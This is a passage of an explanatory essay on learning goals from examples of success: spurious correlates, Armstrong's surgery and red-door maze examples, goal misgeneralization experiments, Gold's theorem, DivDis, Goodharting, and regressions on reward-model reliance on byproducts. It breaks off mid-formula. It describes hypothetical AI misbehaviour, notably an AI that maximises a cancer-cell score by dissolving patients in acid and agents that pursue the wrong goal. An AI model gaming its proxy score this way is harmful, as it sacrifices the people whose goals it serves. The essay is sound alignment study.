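# Learning a goal from examples of success, and removing features that only correlate with it

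## What does it mean to learn a goal from examples of success?

A machine-learning system learns a goal from examples of success when people show it outcomes they count as successful and it has to work out from these what it should bring about. The usual alternative in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, is for a programmer to write a *reward function*, which is a rule that scores each outcome. The system then tries to raise its score. Writing such a rule is laborious and takes technical skill, so Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) set out to do without one in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. To have a robot open a door, a user of their method supplies a few views of the world with the door open. The user doesn't need to know how the robot could open it, and may even find the views on the internet.

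A *positive example* is an outcome that people present as a success. A *feature* is any property of an outcome that the system can detect or compute, such as the angle of the door or the brightness of the room. Successful outcomes of almost any task share many features, but people wanted the outcome because of only a few of them. If the user took every picture in daylight, all the positive examples share daylight as well as the open door.

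Some systems first learn a reward function, called a *reward model*, from the examples and then choose actions that score highly under it. Eysenbach and colleagues' method skips the reward model and learns directly to predict which actions lead to success. With either approach, the system can learn to treat daylight as part of the goal, even though it only correlates with success.

A system's reliance on a feature that merely accompanies success may go unnoticed, because it does no harm while the correlation holds. It can cause errors under *distribution shift*, a change between the situations in training and those the system meets later, because old correlations may no longer hold. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy men were harder to recruit than patients, so the company asked university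 students to donate blood. The two groups therefore also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits. A classifier could separate them by age alone and would then be of little use in a clinic where everyone is old. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for such shifts, includes a milder case in which software learns to spot tumour tissue on slides from some hospitals and must then do so on slides from others, where the staining probably differs.

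### The surgery example

In the four-post series *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) takes the viewpoint of an AI that means well but does not know exactly what people want from it. In the third post, its task is to cure cancer. It has seen examples of surgeons cutting out growths, each with a score that roughly reflected how many cancerous cells remained in the patient (fewer was better). Now it has to treat patients itself. It can cut out the growth with a scalpel, as the surgeons did. It can use a laser, which is much more effective. Or it can dissolve the patient in acid, which gets rid of the cancer cells even more thoroughly.

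An AI that only imitates the surgeons will use the scalpel. Because it has the scores, it can imitate the best operations instead of the average ones, but it can't do much better than a mix of their best points. The laser would do better, but it is hard to find a reason to choose it that doesn't also apply to the acid, since both methods beat the surgeons' scores and neither appears in the examples. If the AI must stay with what the surgeons did, it can't use either method, and if it picks whatever raises the score most, it will choose the acid.

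Armstrong's AI therefore looks at follow-up data on the patients to see which features go with a high score and which with a low one. Armstrong lists six features that it might plausibly find go with a high score.

| Feature that goes with a high score | Why it does | What kind of feature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving the operation | An operation that goes well removes the growth and spares the patient | Valued |
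| Surviving for some years afterwards | Less cancer remains to kill the patient | Valued |
| Thanking the surgeon | The patient is glad of the result | Harmless byproduct |
| Paying more taxes | The patient lives longer, and so pays for longer | Harmless byproduct |
| Being more prone to dementia | The patient lives long enough to develop it | Harmful correlate |
| Complaining about pain | Patients who hear that the operation failed have other things to complain about | Harmful correlate |

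Armstrong explains the taxes, the dementia and the complaints. He gives no reasons for the other three, and the reasons given for them above are the obvious ones. He colour-codes the six by how desirable each really is. A *valued feature* makes the outcome better in the judgement of the people who set the goal. A *byproduct* accompanies success in the examples without making the outcome better, and a *harmful correlate* is a byproduct that people would rather avoid.

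All six features rise with the score, and nothing in the patients' records shows which two are the goal. Armstrong can sort them because he knows what people want from a hospital. The sorting also depends on whose goal it is. A finance ministry that commissioned the system, for example, might put the taxes in the top group. Successful patients complain more about pain, but on Armstrong's account they aren't necessarily in more pain than the others, and may only mention it more because they have nothing worse to mention. People want to avoid the pain itself, which the recorded complaints may not measure.

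Even the unsorted list has some use. Armstrong's first suggestion is to raise the score while keeping this pattern of features intact. That rules out the acid, because a dissolved patient would no longer have features such as surviving and paying tax.

### What brings success about and what makes it good

In research on this problem, the word "causal" can refer to what brought a success about or to what made the outcome count as a success. Suppose a surgeon cuts out a tumour and the patient lives. Cutting is a *cause of success*, something whose presence brings the outcome about, but nobody values it for itself. The patient would gladly lose the tumour without a wound. Survival is a valued feature because it is what made the operation a success, though it did nothing to remove the tumour. The taxes are neither a cause nor valued. Some things are both, such as good general health, which helps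 a patient through surgery and which people also want for its own sake.

An AI can replace a mere cause of success with a better one, such as the scalpel with the laser. If it mistook the cutting for part of the goal, it would keep using the scalpel for no reason. It could also make the opposite mistake and treat the patient's survival as just another means of getting a low cell count. It would then be free to give up survival too, as it would by using the acid.

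Work on reward models mostly uses "causal" to mean "valued". *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature causal if it influences the true reward, and a nuisance variable if it does not. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated robot arm must move its tip to a target. The true reward depends on the distance between tip and target, with a penalty for large control inputs, so the paper classes the joint angles as non-causal. This is correct as a claim about what the reward depends on, though it would be absurd as a claim about mechanics, since the joint angles determine the tip's position.

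Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, carry the same usage over to language models. Their causal attributes of an answer are qualities like factuality and relevance, and their spurious attributes are things like length and formatting. They write the true reward for an answer $A$ to a query $Q$ as

$$R^*(Q, A) = f^*(Q, C(A)),$$

where $C(A)$ stands for the causal attributes alone. It follows that once someone knows the query and the causal attributes, the length of the answer adds nothing to what they know about its quality. In the same way, once someone knows how long and how well a patient lived, the tax returns add nothing about how good the operation was. Srivastava and colleagues further assume that the link from causal attributes to reward would stay the same with another labeller or another source of answers, while the correlations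 with spurious attributes might not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise sets "causal factors" against response length and style. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, prefer the word "core" for the features that decide a preference, which avoids the ambiguity.

The division into causal and spurious attributes fits the taxes and the thanks reasonably well, but it fits dementia badly. People care whether a patient develops dementia, so it is a causal attribute by Srivastava and colleagues' definition, with a minus sign. But it looks spurious in the data, since it rises with the score only because both rise with long life. A reward model should give tax payments no weight, but giving dementia no weight only stops the model from rewarding it, and people would want the model to count it against the outcome.

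Answering the two questions also requires different evidence. An *intervention* sets a feature by outside action to see what changes, rather than observing the feature where it already occurs. Someone who wants to know whether lasers remove tumours can treat some patients with a laser and compare them with untreated patients. But no such trial, however large, can establish that survival is worth having. To learn that, the system needs evidence about people's judgements, and the evidence it can get depends on the form in which people give their examples.

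### Successes, scores and comparisons

In the simplest case, the system sees only examples of success. These examples don't show how anyone reached the outcome. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) points out that a loaded dishwasher contains no information about the long sequence of actions needed to load it. The examples also leave out failures, which is a more serious gap for inferring a goal. If the AI saw only operations that went well, it could count how many of those patients thanked their surgeon, but it couldn't tell whether patients whose operations went badly did so just as often. It therefore couldn't know whether thanks are correlated with success.

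Eysenbach and colleagues put this into an equation. Let $s$ be a state of the world and let $e = 1$ mean that the task is solved. Then

$$p(e = 1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e = 1)}{p_U(s)}\, p_U(e = 1),$$

where the subscript $U$ refers to the user who collected the examples. The success examples give an estimate of $p_U(s \mid e = 1)$, which is how common the state is among successes. They give no estimate of $p_U(s)$, how often the user was in that state whether or not it worked. Suppose that of 100 successes, 80 came from one method and 20 from another. The first method looks better. But if the user tried the first 800 times and the second 20 times, the first works one time in ten and the second works every time.

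A method that learns from successes alone therefore has to assume something about $p_U(s)$. A convenient assumption is that the user met each state as often as the system does in its own experience. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their method can succeed even when this is false, but they also describe how it might fail. A person who tidies up usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly deals with the lowest shelf. High shelves are then common among the successes and rare in the robot's experience, so the robot would learn to favor high shelves over low ones, even though the person used them only because of their own height. The alternative they offer is to plan for the worst case over all possible values of $p_U(s)$.

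Scored outcomes supply the missing contrast. Armstrong's AI can compile a list of correlates only because it can compare operations that left few cancer cells with operations that left many. But a score that counts only cancer cells leaves out everything else that matters to the patient, which is why the acid scores best.

With language models, developers more often collect comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the two answers with that label form a *preference pair*. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that part of the appeal is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A pair can also consist of something other than text. In a feeding task that Tien and colleagues study, a simulated robot might bring a spoon to a person's mouth in one run and spill the food in the other.

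To turn such labels into a reward model, researchers commonly use a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outcomes, the probability that a person prefers $B$ is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead for $B$ gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding a hundred points to every outcome would change nothing. Comparisons therefore show which of two outcomes is better, but not whether either is good. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer is often just the best of those offered, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

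A comparison also covers two whole outcomes. If the better answer is both more accurate and longer, we can't tell from the label which property made it preferred. A *tie* is a pair whose members are equally good. Moya and colleagues build ties from answers that match in their core features but differ in their spurious ones, and choose the winner at random with equal probability, so the spurious difference doesn't predict which answer wins in these pairs. People can make such pairs deliberately only if they have some idea of which features should count.

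Learning a goal from examples of any form involves two tasks. The first is to infer the goal by finding the valued features among all those that accompany success. The second is to remove anything the system has learned that isn't part of the goal, for instance by asking people which features it may ignore. Success at the first task would make the second much easier, but a reward model normally learns from all the features together, and in the surgery data the patients who lived long lives also had dementia.

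## Why do the same examples fit more than one goal?

When two features always occur together, a goal based on either one fits the examples equally well. The surgery data only came close to this, since some patients live long without dementia. Armstrong's *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (2020) gives an example in which the two features always occur together. An agent learns to navigate a maze to a red door, and the episode ends when it gets there. The maze contains no other door and nothing else that is red. The agent then enters a new maze, where the only door is blue and the only red thing is a window.

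Armstrong lists six reward functions that fit the training. Three reward the agent for reaching something, and three reward it for each turn it spends beside that thing. Both kinds fit because every episode ended when the agent arrived, so it never had a chance to stay.

| If the reward is for | then in the new maze the agent should |
|---|---|
| reaching a red door | do nothing in particular, as there is no red door |
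| reaching a door | go to the blue door |
| reaching a red object | go to the red window |
| each turn beside a red door | do nothing in particular, as there is no red door |
| each turn beside a door | go to the blue door and stay there |
| each turn beside a red object | go to the red window and stay there |

Armstrong thinks the "stay" rewards are less likely than the others, and says that more candidates exist. One might be a reward for ending the episode quickly, in which case reaching the door was only a means to that end. If the agent can't ask anyone, he would send it to both the door and the window, in an order that depends on the layout and on how likely each goal is. If the episode still hasn't ended, only the "stay" rewards matter, and the agent should stay permanently beside whichever object is more likely to be the right one.

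Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Most preferred the gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem.

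Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation is that the agents had learned to respond to brightness in particular colour channels, rather than to "yellow" or "line". An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one for each channel (red, green and blue), and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent that finds its goal through the green grid will treat a green line just like the old yellow one, while an agent that relies on the red grid hardly registers the green line and goes to the gem. When the researchers tested this on plain black backgrounds, they found a reasonably strong relationship, though weaker than they expected, so something else probably played a part. Someone listing candidate goals for these agents would have thought of colour and shape, but probably not "whatever is bright in the green grid".

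### When more examples help

It might seem that enough red doors would settle the question in the end. That depends on how the examples came about, as a calculation with Bayes' rule makes clear. Let $h$ be a candidate goal and $X$ the examples. Then

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The *prior* $P(h)$ is how probable the goal $h$ was before the agent saw any examples, and the *likelihood* $P(X \mid h)$ is how probable the examples $X$ would be if $h$ were the goal.

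Suppose a building has 10 red doors, 50 red objects (counting those doors) and 100 doors in all. A teacher picks three examples at random from the things that fit the goal, and all three are red doors. If the goal is "red door", the chance of picking these three is $(1/10)^3$. If it is "red object", the chance is $(1/50)^3$, and if it is "door", $(1/100)^3$. The likelihoods are in the ratio 1000 to 8 to 1. If the three goals were equally probable to start with, "red door" now has a probability of about 99%.

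Cognitive scientists call this the *size principle*. A goal that covers $|h|$ things gives $n$ examples a likelihood of $1/|h|^n$, so each further example favours the narrower goals more strongly. If any door would have done, three red ones in a row would be a strange coincidence. The absence of blue doors is therefore evidence that they don't count, even though nobody has told the learner so.

Seeing only red doors is evidence about the goal only if the teacher could have picked a blue door. If the building had only red doors, the learner would see red doors whichever goal was right. The likelihoods would then be equal, and the probabilities would stay equal to the prior however many examples the learner saw. Armstrong's training maze is like this, because it never contained another door or another red object.

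A learner who isn't sure how the teacher chose the examples also learns much less from them. If it thinks the teacher was equally likely to have chosen freely from everything that counts or from only the 10 red doors, the ratio drops from 1000:8:1 to roughly 2:1:1. If the teacher chose only from the red doors, the examples are equally likely under every goal, so even many more red doors would do little to rule out the broad goals.

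Even in the favourable case, a learner that has chosen "red door" has not learned what to do in a maze without one. If it falls back on the other two goals, the same three examples favour the window over the blue door by 8 to 1, only because the building has fewer red objects than doors. With 150 red objects instead of 50, they would favour the door by more than 3 to 1.

### What positive examples cannot settle

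In 1967 Mark Gold proved that some goals can't be learned from positive examples alone. He was studying language, but his model treats a language as a set of strings, and the argument works for sets of anything. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the model as a game. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is the true set. An opponent presents members of the true set one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually present every member. After each one, the learner guesses which candidate is the true set. Nobody tells it whether a guess is right, and it never sees a non-member. The learner *identifies* the set *in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is always right.

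Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. The opponent presents 1 repeatedly. The learner must eventually guess {1}, or it would fail whenever {1} was the true set. The opponent then adds 2, and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}. If the opponent continues this way forever, it will present every positive whole number, so the true set is the infinite one. But the learner will have changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on that set.

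A learner could avoid this by guessing the infinite set from the start, but then it would fail on all the others. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, a learner that guesses too large a set will never see a counterexample, because everything the opponent shows it also belongs to the larger set. Negative examples would remove the difficulty. Gold's theorem covers any collection that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set, so identification fails even for the regular languages, a simple family that a machine with finite memory can recognise.

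The theorem applies only loosely to the maze. The maze has three candidate goals, and a learner can identify the true member of any finite list in the limit. It can guess "red door" until it sees a blue door or a red window among the successes, and then switch. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that no fixed number of examples guarantees the right answer, but the learner will eventually find it. In another respect the maze is harder than Gold's game, because the opponent in the game has to show every member eventually, while blue doors never appear in the training maze even if they count. The size principle doesn't help the learner in Gold's game, because the opponent may choose the order of examples to mislead.

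Cognitive scientists have argued about Gold's theorem for decades because children seem to learn their language with little explicit correction. Many took this as evidence that part of the ability must be innate. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about exactly what the theorem shows.

A system that only has to produce new successes may not need to identify the goal. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list of infinite sets, some algorithm will eventually produce only new and valid members of the true set, even against the same opponent. In an example from *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a model that writes Python doesn't need to recover the language's full grammar as long as its programs are valid. But the algorithm may draw its output from an ever narrower part of the set. According to *Representative Language Generation* (2025), earlier work had shown that producing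 the full breadth of the set is as hard as identifying it. For context-free languages, a richer class that includes most programming syntax, *Language Generation* (2025) proves that there is no computable bound on how many examples a learner needs, even when the list of candidates is finite.

In a building full of doors, an agent could avoid this problem by choosing only red doors, which are correct under all three goals. But it would never learn whether blue doors are also correct, so in a maze with only a blue door and a red window, it still wouldn't know which to choose.

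### What behaviour cannot settle

Watching someone act gives more information than a collection of outcomes, but it doesn't determine a reward function either. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from the behaviour of the person or machine pursuing it. Suppose the learner watches an expert walk straight to the red door in the training maze. All six of Armstrong's rewards fit this behaviour, and so does a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling every reward wouldn't change what the expert does. Adding a point for each step towards the door and subtracting one for each step back wouldn't favour one route to the door over another, because the extra points on any such route add up to the starting distance.

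If the learner could watch the expert in other mazes, it would soon see whether the expert was after doors or red things, but no amount of watching would rule out the zero reward or determine the reward's scale. The scale is harmless while a system pursues a single reward function, because doubling the reward doesn't change its choices. It becomes a problem when a system has to weigh several candidate reward functions against each other.

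All of this assumes that the expert acts perfectly. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say it is faulty to assume that human demonstrators are optimising a reward function, since people are often irrational or ill-informed. If the expert can make mistakes, even more reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Staying with the clear cases

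One response is to accept that the examples fit more than one goal and to act only where the choice between those goals makes no difference. Taylor and colleagues propose that systems learn *conservative concepts*, which leave out highly untypical cases. They imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit an extremely tiny screwdriver, which would be cheap to produce but useless. The narrowest rule would admit only the 10,000 screwdrivers shown, so the system could make nothing, because it can't copy any of them exactly. People would want a rule between these two that yields a fairly average screwdriver.

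It is hard to say where in between the boundary should go. One suggestion in the proposal is to count something as positive only if every plausible reading of the examples includes it. Another is to train the system until a second system can't tell its products from real examples, but this may be too strict if, say, the first system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used in the examples. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that "conservative" refers to a single natural idea.

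In the maze, a conservative agent would go only to red doors. This is sensible if a mistake would do serious harm, but the new maze has no red doors, so the agent would do nothing and never reach the right object, though it would also avoid the wrong one.

### Keeping several goals and asking

The agent could instead keep all the goals that fit the examples and find out which is right. Taylor and colleagues describe a framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives an answer only when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the answer, which rules out some of the hypotheses. Under certain conditions, the learner asks only a limited number of times and never makes a critical error. One condition is that the initial set contains a correct hypothesis. When the proposal appeared, researchers had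 efficient versions only for simple kinds of hypothesis, such as small finite sets.

An ordinary neural network doesn't keep a list of hypotheses, and usually settles on one way of fitting its data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method called DivDis to make a network learn several. Their running example is a set of photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so that a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, or heads. Each head has to label the training photographs correctly. The heads also see unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier, and there the training pushes their predictions towards statistical independence. For heads $i$ and $j$ it reduces the quantity

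$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big),$$

which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's, and which is zero when it reveals nothing. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to its neighbour would rely on the same feature. Once the heads have learned different rules, a person labels a few of the pictures on which they disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and the system keeps the head that got those right.

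Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data, so the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on the group of test pictures where it did worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks. Training several networks doesn't help much if they all tend to rely on the same simple feature. In tests with complete correlation, DivDis also did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

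Later work found that the results depend heavily on the choice of unlabelled pictures. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) analyses a simple case with a version of DivDis that learns one hypothesis after another. If the first hypothesis relies on the background, the second must be independent of it, which means disagreeing with it on half of the unlabelled pictures. The correct hypothesis disagrees with the first wherever the background is misleading, so in this case the method finds it only if the background is misleading in exactly half of the pictures. A rival method, D-BAT, which maximises disagreement, succeeds under completely different conditions. Someone using either method would need to know roughly how often the correlation fails in the new setting.

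The unlabelled images also help keep the list of candidates short. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong describes images that show one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also be enough to sort the images, and so would hundreds of other pieces. The learner has a reason to separate top from bottom if the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, and to separate left from right if they include digits made of mismatched halves.

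For the maze agent, pictures of the new maze would have the same effect. They would show that redness and doors don't always occur together, and one answer from a person would then be enough to decide between the blue door and the window. The agent would still need to ask whether to reach the object or stay beside it.

### Acting on a mixture of goals

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask which goal is right. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) examines when such an agent can safely act on a mixture of its candidate goals. ("Goodharting" means pursuing an imperfect measure of a goal so hard that the goal itself suffers.) He imagines a robot that can stand on a left square or a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to the goal that rewards each turn on the left and 49.9% to the goal that rewards each turn on the right. The robot maximises expected reward by going left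 and staying there for ever.

Armstrong argues that this needn't be reckless, though it looks that way. A person who wants the robot on the right, but doesn't know beforehand which way the odds will come out, should still prefer the rule "pick the likelier square and stay" to one that makes the robot walk back and forth, since walking wastes turns. In his view, people fear such behaviour because they know things about their goals that they haven't told the robot. He gives four conditions under which he thinks they shouldn't fear it unduly.

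The agent should weigh all its candidate goals by their probability instead of acting only on the most likely one. In the new maze, if "red door" is the most likely goal, an agent that acts on it alone has no reason to move, while an agent that weighs all six candidates will visit the door and the window.

The agent should also put the candidate goals on a common scale, which it can't infer from behaviour. Suppose it is standing by the blue door with 1,000 turns left, and a round trip to the window takes 20. It assigns a 30% probability to "reach a red object", which gives one point once, and 5% to "stay beside a door", which gives one point per turn. Counting only these two goals, the trip gains 0.3 points on average and loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, so the agent stays. The less likely goal determines the choice only because it gives points more often. If the agent rescales both goals so that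 each can give at most one point in total, the average loss falls to 0.001 and it makes the trip. Armstrong concedes that every standard way of rescaling introduces its own small distortions.

Another condition is that if people's goals have *diminishing returns*, where more of the same thing is worth less and less, the agent's candidate goals must have them too. Once the agent has visited both objects, it faces the robot's choice between two places to stand. Armstrong considers the case where the next turn on a square is worth $1/(\log n + 1)$ after $n$ turns there, or about 0.18 after a hundred turns. As long as the robot also discounts later rewards, its best plan is to keep returning to both squares, whatever the odds. A commenter on the post objected that the right rate might be hard to infer, and that a wrong one could bring back a milder version of the same problem. The maze examples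 contain no information about this rate. The conflict would matter less if the door and the window were close enough for the agent to stand beside both.

The remaining condition is that the right goal is among the candidates and doesn't start with an unfairly low probability. Armstrong thinks this is the hardest condition to ensure, because a learner that favours simple goals will tend to give low probability to the complicated ones that people have.

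Rohin Shah, who also commented on the post, pointed out that the whole argument assumes the agent can't learn anything more about its reward. If it can, optimising either the most likely reward or the average reward is almost always worse than learning more, and Armstrong agreed. Suppose the agent in the maze has 1,000 turns left and knows that it should stay beside one of the two objects, with a 60% chance that it is the door. If it guesses, it can expect 600 useful turns. If it asks first, it gets all 1,000 minus the turns it uses to ask, so it should be willing to use up to 400 turns to get an answer. If the chance were 99%, it should use no more than 10.

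But the agent can only ask about goals it has thought of. Perhaps people wanted it to get out of the building, and the red door counted as success because it was the exit. If the blue door in the new maze opens onto a cupboard, neither "the door" nor "the window" is correct, and a person who has to choose between them will mislead the agent. It would do better to also accept answers that aren't on its list.

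## When does a learner come to rely on a byproduct?

In the red-door maze, colour and shape always occurred together, so a learner could not separate them using the examples. Most byproducts correlate with success only imperfectly. Longer answers tend to be better, for instance, but some long answers are bad, and a learner that sees enough of these could discover that length itself is worth nothing and give it no weight. But with other data in which length and quality are just as strongly correlated, it may give length more weight than quality. A small calculation shows what determines the outcome.

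### A regression with two features

Suppose a learner has to predict the true value $V$ of an outcome from a valued feature $C$ and a byproduct $S$. All three average zero. $V$ and $S$ each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The learner predicts $w_C C + w_S S$ and picks the two weights by least squares, which means making the average squared error as small as possible. Setting the derivatives of that error to zero gives

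$$w_C\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + w_S\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,S) = \mathrm{Cov}(C,V),$$

$$w_C\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,S) + w_S\,\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Cov}(S,V).$$

The learner has unlimited data, so it knows these variances and covariances exactly.

If $C$ equals $V$, the equations become $w_C + 0.9\,w_S = 1$ and $0.9\,w_C + w_S = 0.9$, whose solution is $w_C = 1$, $w_S = 0$. The byproduct would be a good predictor on its own, but it adds nothing once the learner has $C$. Likewise, the tax returns in the surgery example add nothing once the system has exact records of how each patient fared.

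Now suppose the learner sees $C$ only through noise, so that $C = V + N$, where $N$ has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to everything else. The variance of $C$ rises to 2, while the covariances stay as they were:

$$2\,w_C + 0.9\,w_S = 1, \qquad 0.9\,w_C + w_S = 0.9.$$

The right-hand equation gives $w_S = 0.9 - 0.9\,w_C$. Putting this into the other one gives $1.19\,w_C = 0.19$, so $w_C \approx 0.16$ and $w_S \approx 0.76$. Most of the weight has moved to the byproduct, although its correlation with $V$ hasn't changed. This is the right choice for predicting $V$ in the training data, since the average squared error is 0.16 with both features and would be 0.5 with $C$ alone. Reward models for language are probably often in this position, because an answer's length is much easier to detect than its accuracy. Even a noise variance of about 0.21 is enough to make the two weights equal.

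The learner can also come to use the byproduct when it sees $C$ perfectly. Engineers often add a *ridge penalty* to the error, which charges the learner for large weights so that it doesn't fit accidents of a small sample. With $C = V$ again and a penalty of $0.1\,(w_C^2 + w_S^2)$, the equations become

$$1.1\,w_C + 0.9\,w_S = 1, \qquad 0.9\,w_C + 1.1\,w_S = 0.9,$$

and the solution is $w_C = 0.29/0.40 = 0.725$ and $w_S = 0.09/0.40 = 0.225$. The penalty acts on squares, so two moderate weights cost less than one large one. Weights of 1 and 0 predict perfectly but cost 0.1 in penalty. Sharing the weight costs about 0.058 in penalty and 0.015 in error. In the equations, the penalty has exactly the same effect as adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to both features.

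Stopping training early has a similar effect. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. When $C = V$, it fits what the two features have in common quickly and how they differ slowly, because the common part has 19 times as much variance as the difference. By the time it has fitted 98% of the common part, the weights are about 0.58 and 0.40. They would reach 1 and 0 if training continued.

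In all these cases the learner was predicting the true value. But people's ratings may also depend directly on the byproduct. If raters report $V + 0.2\,S$ because they like length a little for its own sake, a learner with an exact view of $C$ and no penalty ends up with weights of 1 and 0.2. These weights predict the ratings perfectly, so neither a clearer view of $C$ nor more ratings from the same people would help.

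### Simple features first

Neural networks can also come to rely on a byproduct because they have to learn to detect a feature before they can use it, and they tend to learn simple features first. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on artificial data with several features that each predicted the label. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes, while every other feature divided them into five alternating bands. The trained networks did no better than chance at telling the classes apart when the researchers scrambled the simplest feature, but still ranked every case correctly when they scrambled all the others instead. Adding more of the complicated features made no difference.

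Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined simplicity bias for small networks, based on how few dimensions of the input one can keep without changing the network's output much. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a simplified model of a network in which one part uses the byproduct and another uses the core feature. It proves that if the byproduct's signal is strong enough compared with the core feature's, the part that uses the byproduct learns faster early in training and dominates the output.

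A preference for simple features can also help, if the valued feature is the easier one to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes tests on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel that also predicts the label. The standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, mostly learns whichever feature is dominant, while the newer Muon learns both at about the same rate. Stochastic gradient descent was better at recognising the digit itself when the pixel was faint, but Muon was better when the pixel was brighter.

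It is harder to say what "simple" means for something like the background of a photograph. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, answer this for linear regression with many features. Their running example is a picture of a boat on a blue background. To measure reliance, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and keep the background. If $\tilde{x}$ is the new object, $y$ the old background and $g$ the label of the original picture, the reliance of a model $f$ is

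$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, y),\, g\big).$$

The truck carries no information about the original label, so if the output still follows that label, the model must be using the background.

Bombari and Mondelli assume that the label depends only on the object, apart from random noise. They prove that without a ridge penalty, and with enough examples to determine all the weights, reliance is zero on average. With a penalty, it generally isn't zero, as in the two-feature case, and they derive a formula for its size in this larger setting. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance. An engineer who tunes the penalty for accuracy on such data will therefore end up with some reliance on the background without noticing.

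In this account, a byproduct's simplicity corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, its variance along the direction in which it varies most. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to affect the prediction, so a penalty on weights barely reduces its influence. In the two-feature example, if the learner receives the exact valued feature on a scale where its variance is 0.1 instead of 1, the ridge penalty of 0.1 has ten times as strong an effect on that feature. In the original units, the weight on the valued feature falls from 0.725 to 0.21, and the weight on the byproduct rises from 0.225 to 0.65.

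Removing the explicit penalty may not be enough. Bombari and Mondelli also study a *random features* model, a simple stand-in for a neural network in which the number of parameters can grow independently of the data. They show that it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, and that the effective size of this penalty depends on the number of parameters.

### Preference training

The results so far concern a learner that predicts a label for one outcome at a time. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about preference pairs in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyse *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the pairs without first fitting a reward model.

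In their model, each answer has a list of features $\phi$, and the system scores it by a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi$. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the winning answer minus those of the losing one. DPO adjusts the weights to make the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde{\theta}^\top \Delta\phi\big)$$

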